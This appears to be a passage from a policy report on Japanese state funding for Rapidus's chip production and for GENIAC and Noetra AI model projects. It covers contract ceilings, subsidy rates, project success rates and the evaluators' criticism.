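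Rapidus also faces a yearly check. In April 2026, METI approved the company's new budget only after outside experts reviewed its progress. A METI subcommittee on next-generation chips also sets milestones and monitors the business plan. METI can therefore withhold new money in any year, which gives it more control than a single halfway review would.

Outsiders cannot judge how strict these checks are. Hamada, a member of the 2026 evaluation panel, asked METI to report the experts' findings on individual projects. METI declined because the findings contain sensitive company information and the experts had not written them for publication.

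GENIAC's model projects have no halfway review, and a six-month project can finish before a yearly committee meets. The next call for applications partly replaces a stage gate, because developers that want more money must reapply and reviewers consider their earlier GENIAC results. Eleven of the 24 developers on NEDO's list of winners in the 2025 round, *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システムの開発(GENIAC)」実施予定先一覧*, had won before. One of those 11, the self-driving company Turing, had missed its target in the first round.

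### Rapidus's contracts and ceilings

The ceilings below come from METI's evaluation. Front-end work forms circuits on silicon wafers, and back-end work assembles the finished chips into packages.

| Fiscal year | Front-end (billion yen) | Back-end (billion yen) | Total (billion yen) | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70.0 | – | 70.0 | Choosing the site, agreeing a partnership with IBM, ordering lithography equipment |
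| 2023 | 260.0 | – | 260.0 | Laying the factory's foundations, sending researchers to IBM |
| 2024 | 536.5 | 53.5 | 590.0 | Installing equipment, starting packaging research |
| 2025 | 675.5 | 127.0 | 802.5 | Starting the pilot line, preparing an early design kit for customers |
| 2026 | 514.1 | 117.4 | 631.5 | Releasing the design kit, reducing defects (planned) |
| Total | 2,056.1 | 297.9 | 2,354.0 | |

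The total is an upper limit, equal to about two thirds of the fund's budget. METI does not give the actual payments. If Rapidus was paid the maximum allowed through fiscal 2025, it received 1,722.5 billion yen, or three quarters of what NEDO had spent from the fund's main budget line by March 2026.

METI's evaluation lists both Rapidus contracts as entrustment in its project table, but describes the company's support as a subsidy in the opening summary. Entrustment is almost certainly correct, because METI's financing plan for Rapidus also describes the money as commissioned research.

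*Japan adds 631.5bn yen more to support Rapidus 2nm chip production* (2026), a Jiji Press report in The Nation, gives a higher total of 2,454 billion yen for cumulative state support. The extra 100 billion yen matches the state's first purchase of Rapidus shares, which it made with money from outside the fund.

METI expects to add about 300 billion yen for research in fiscal 2027, which would bring the ceilings to about 2.65 trillion yen. It estimates that the whole 2-nanometre project will cost more than 4 trillion yen, and that the next generations, starting with 1.4 nanometres, will cost at least 3 trillion yen.

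### How research money becomes state shares

NEDO owns buildings and equipment that Rapidus uses for the commissioned research. METI plans for the state to transfer these to Rapidus in fiscal 2027 or 2028 in exchange for shares. Rapidus would own the assets without paying cash, and the state would receive a stake in return for part of its research spending. The fund's spending on wages and materials left no assets to exchange. METI's financing plan gives no value for the buildings and equipment, so the size of the stake is unclear.

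The state also buys Rapidus shares for cash through the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), under a law on information processing whose amendments took effect in August 2025. IPA invested 100 billion yen in February 2026, alongside 167.6 billion from 32 private companies. METI budgeted another 150 billion yen for such investment in fiscal 2026.

As the largest shareholder, the state intends to hold only minimal voting rights in normal times. In an emergency it would take two thirds of the votes, or as close to that as possible. It also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto important decisions, for example to stop technology from leaking abroad.

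METI wants private investors to put about 1 trillion yen in total into Rapidus, and banks to lend it more than 2 trillion yen from fiscal 2027, partly with state guarantees. Rapidus aims to go public around fiscal 2031. If the company fails, the state could lose money on its shares and guarantees as well as its research contracts.

METI's rules may require companies to return research costs for commissioned network projects. METI does not mention a similar rule for commissioned chip projects, so shares appear to be the state's main way of recovering money from Rapidus.

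### What a GENIAC subsidy covers

The fund pays large companies half of their eligible costs, and small companies, start-ups and academic institutions two thirds. In the 2025 round, METI and NEDO counted only computing and outside data preparation as eligible, so developers covered their own staff costs.

Suppose a developer's computing bill is 300 million yen before consumption tax:

- A large company receives 150 million yen and pays 150 million.
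- A start-up receives 200 million yen and pays 100 million.

NEDO covers all eligible costs that an academic partner incurs in joint research. If a university spent 60 million of the start-up's 300 million, the subsidy would be 60 million plus two thirds of the remaining 240 million, or 220 million, and the start-up would pay the other 80 million. Joint research and other outsourced research must normally stay below half of all eligible costs.

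The subsidy covers a smaller share of the whole project. If the start-up in the simpler example also spent 150 million yen on staff, its 200-million-yen subsidy would cover 44% of a 450-million-yen project.

Developers report on commercialisation every year for five years after the project. If the results earn money, NEDO may require the developers to repay some or all of the subsidy.

In its 2026 evaluation, METI gives the rates of one half and two thirds for the whole programme, not by round. These rates probably also applied in the first two rounds, but the first may have differed because METI wrote special cost-sharing rules when it created theme g3.

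Neither METI's evaluation nor NEDO's list of the 2025 winners includes the sum awarded to each developer. The 2025 limit of 10 billion yen implies an average of at most about 417 million yen per project. The first round's initial limit of 8.4 billion yen implies an average of at most 840 million yen for its ten projects, unless METI raised the limit.

### The calls from 2023 to 2026

| Call | Subject | Awards |
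|---|---|---|
| November 2023, with an extra call in February 2024 | Foundation models, first round | 10 |
| July 2024 | Foundation models, second round | 19 |
| March 2025 | Foundation models, third round | 24 |
| Early 2026, closing on 19 March | Models for particular fields | Not in METI's June table |
| Spring 2026 | Robot foundation models | Include SB Intuitions |

For the call that closed on 19 March 2026, METI and NEDO changed the name of theme g3 to refer to models for particular fields instead of "competitive" models. Over the first three rounds, the models became more specialised and the number of awards rose, even though METI had planned to narrow the group it supported.

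Robotics developers receive the same rates, but METI lets them claim for robots, other machinery and staff as well as computing. At a briefing on 25 May 2026, METI and NEDO labelled the robotics call as GX-funded. The money probably comes from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, for which METI listed robotics models, subsidies and GX money.

One winner was SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary. The company announced in *製造現場を自動化するロボット向けのVLA基盤モデルおよび遠隔支援システムの開発が、経済産業省とNEDOが推進する国家プロジェクトGENIACに採択* (2026) that it would train a model for two-armed factory robots on about 10,000 hours of manufacturing data. A separate model is meant to predict failures so that a person can take over remotely.

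GENIAC also pays for collecting data, including call-centre recordings, camera footage from shops and building sites, medical images and records of robots' movements. For this work, METI offers either a fixed amount or the usual one half or two thirds of costs, and it commissions early demonstrations outright.

NEDO also uses the fund to commission other AI work. It has hired the AI Robot Association to build a shared data platform, as Chiang and Chan report in *Japan's NEDO commissions AIRoA to build data platform for robot foundation models*. For research on robots that use touch, NEDO offered up to 10 billion yen over at most five years and agreed to cover the full cost. That single project could therefore receive as much as all the winners of GENIAC's 2025 round combined.

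### Results of the model projects

In the June 2026 table, METI counts 5 of the 10 first-round projects and 17 of the 19 second-round projects as having met their targets. It lists all 24 projects from the 2025 round as on schedule. These developers missed their targets:

| Round | Developer | Planned model |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research Organization of Information and Systems (National Institute of Informatics) | An open Japanese language model with 175 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training |
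| First | Turing | A model for self-driving that combines text, images and video |
| First | Sakana AI | Small, efficient models for autonomous software agents |
| First | Fujitsu | Models that turn text into networks of facts and reason from them |
| First | ELYZA | A large general model with strong Japanese |
| Second | Kotoba Technologies Japan | A model for real-time spoken conversation |
| Second | EQUES | A language model for pharmacy and drug companies |

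METI blames missed targets across the fund on outside causes such as world events, without explaining each case. For the AI projects, the difficulty of the targets may matter as much. According to NEDO's project summaries, Fujitsu aimed to beat the world's best results by ten points on several tests. The University of Tokyo, which met its target, planned to have eight teams build small models, followed by one larger model, and to give 100 developers experience.

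Some developers also designed their own tests. Karakuri planned to write a benchmark for Japanese customer support and then get the world's best score on it. Stockmark aimed to match or beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at reading complex business documents, using its own evaluation set. SyntheticGestalt set a more independent goal, a top-three place on every standard benchmark for AI drug discovery. METI counts all three as successes. NEDO's summaries describe the developers' plans, so the final assessments may have used more detailed targets.

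Each developer's target was agreed for its own project, so meeting it is little guide to how the developer's model compares with others. The rise from 50% to 89% between the two rounds could reflect greater experience, easier targets or the move to specialised models, but the published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

NEDO exempts GENIAC's model projects from interim targets because they are short. They still count towards the final goal, which is for at least 80% of completed projects, excluding feasibility studies and training, to meet their targets. METI reported a provisional 80% for fiscal 2025. But its project table lists 45 successes among 57 completed projects, or 78.9%, so the fund seems to have reached its goal only through rounding. The success rate was 76% for GENIAC projects and 82% for the others.

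Atsushi Akisawa, a professor on the evaluation panel, objected to using this rate as a short-term measure of the fund's effect and proposed measuring gains in technology and competitiveness. METI replied that experts consider international technical standards when they set and assess targets. That may make individual targets more demanding, but it does not make results comparable across projects.

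### The evaluators' scores

Five members of the panel graded the whole project, including Rapidus, GENIAC and the network research. METI converted their grades into points, with 3 for an A, 2 for a B, 1 for a C and 0 for a D.

| Criterion | Average score |
|---|---|
| Position and significance | 2.8 |
| Path to practical results | 2.4 |
| Intellectual property and standards | 2.8 |
| Outcome targets and prospects | 2.6 |
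| Output targets and achievement | 2.4 |
| Organisation | 2.6 |
| Recipients' share of costs | 2.8 |
| Research and development plan | 2.6 |

Nobody gave a C or D. The two lowest averages were for the path to practical results and the achievement of targets, which matches the panel's written criticism. Hamada wrote that good totals across many projects did not show whether the state had got the results it wanted. She also asked METI to manage the risks of Rapidus carefully because the company receives a large share of the budget.

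Wakabayashi was more positive about Rapidus, saying its speed had surprised the industry worldwide. But he thought the selection panels leaned towards academics and often knew too little about smaller companies, and that this favoured large ones. METI answered that the fund had chosen many small and medium-sized companies. GENIAC's winners support that answer for AI, but the number of winners does not show which companies received most of the money.

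### Noetra's separate project

The 387.3 billion yen that METI awarded in June 2026 for a national AI model is the separate grant for multimodal models in its fiscal 2026 budget, not money from the Post-5G fund. NEDO's *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧* names the recipients as Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank and other firms, and the research institute AIST. NEDO describes GENIAC as part of the Post-5G project and the new model as a separate project.

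Noetra will develop the main models, while AIST leads longer-term research on theory and model design. They plan to start with language and reasoning, then add images, video and sound, and eventually build models that understand physical space. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業* cites the dependence of Japan's specialised models on foreign base models as one reason for the project. Noetra and AIST plan to release the trained models' weights (learned parameters) within Japan during the project.

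The developers in Japan's domestic AI project could release a first model in fiscal 2026 and an improved one each year after that, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). Engineers from SoftBank and Preferred Networks will take part. Preferred Networks also won GENIAC awards in 2024 and 2025.

Noetra's first-year funding is almost 39 times the limit for GENIAC's entire 2025 round and more than 13 times the 29 billion yen that METI added to the fund for generative AI in fiscal 2023. Total support could reach 1 trillion yen over five years, with later payments depending on progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*). NEDO commissions the work, so Noetra's terms are closer to Rapidus's than to those of GENIAC's developers.
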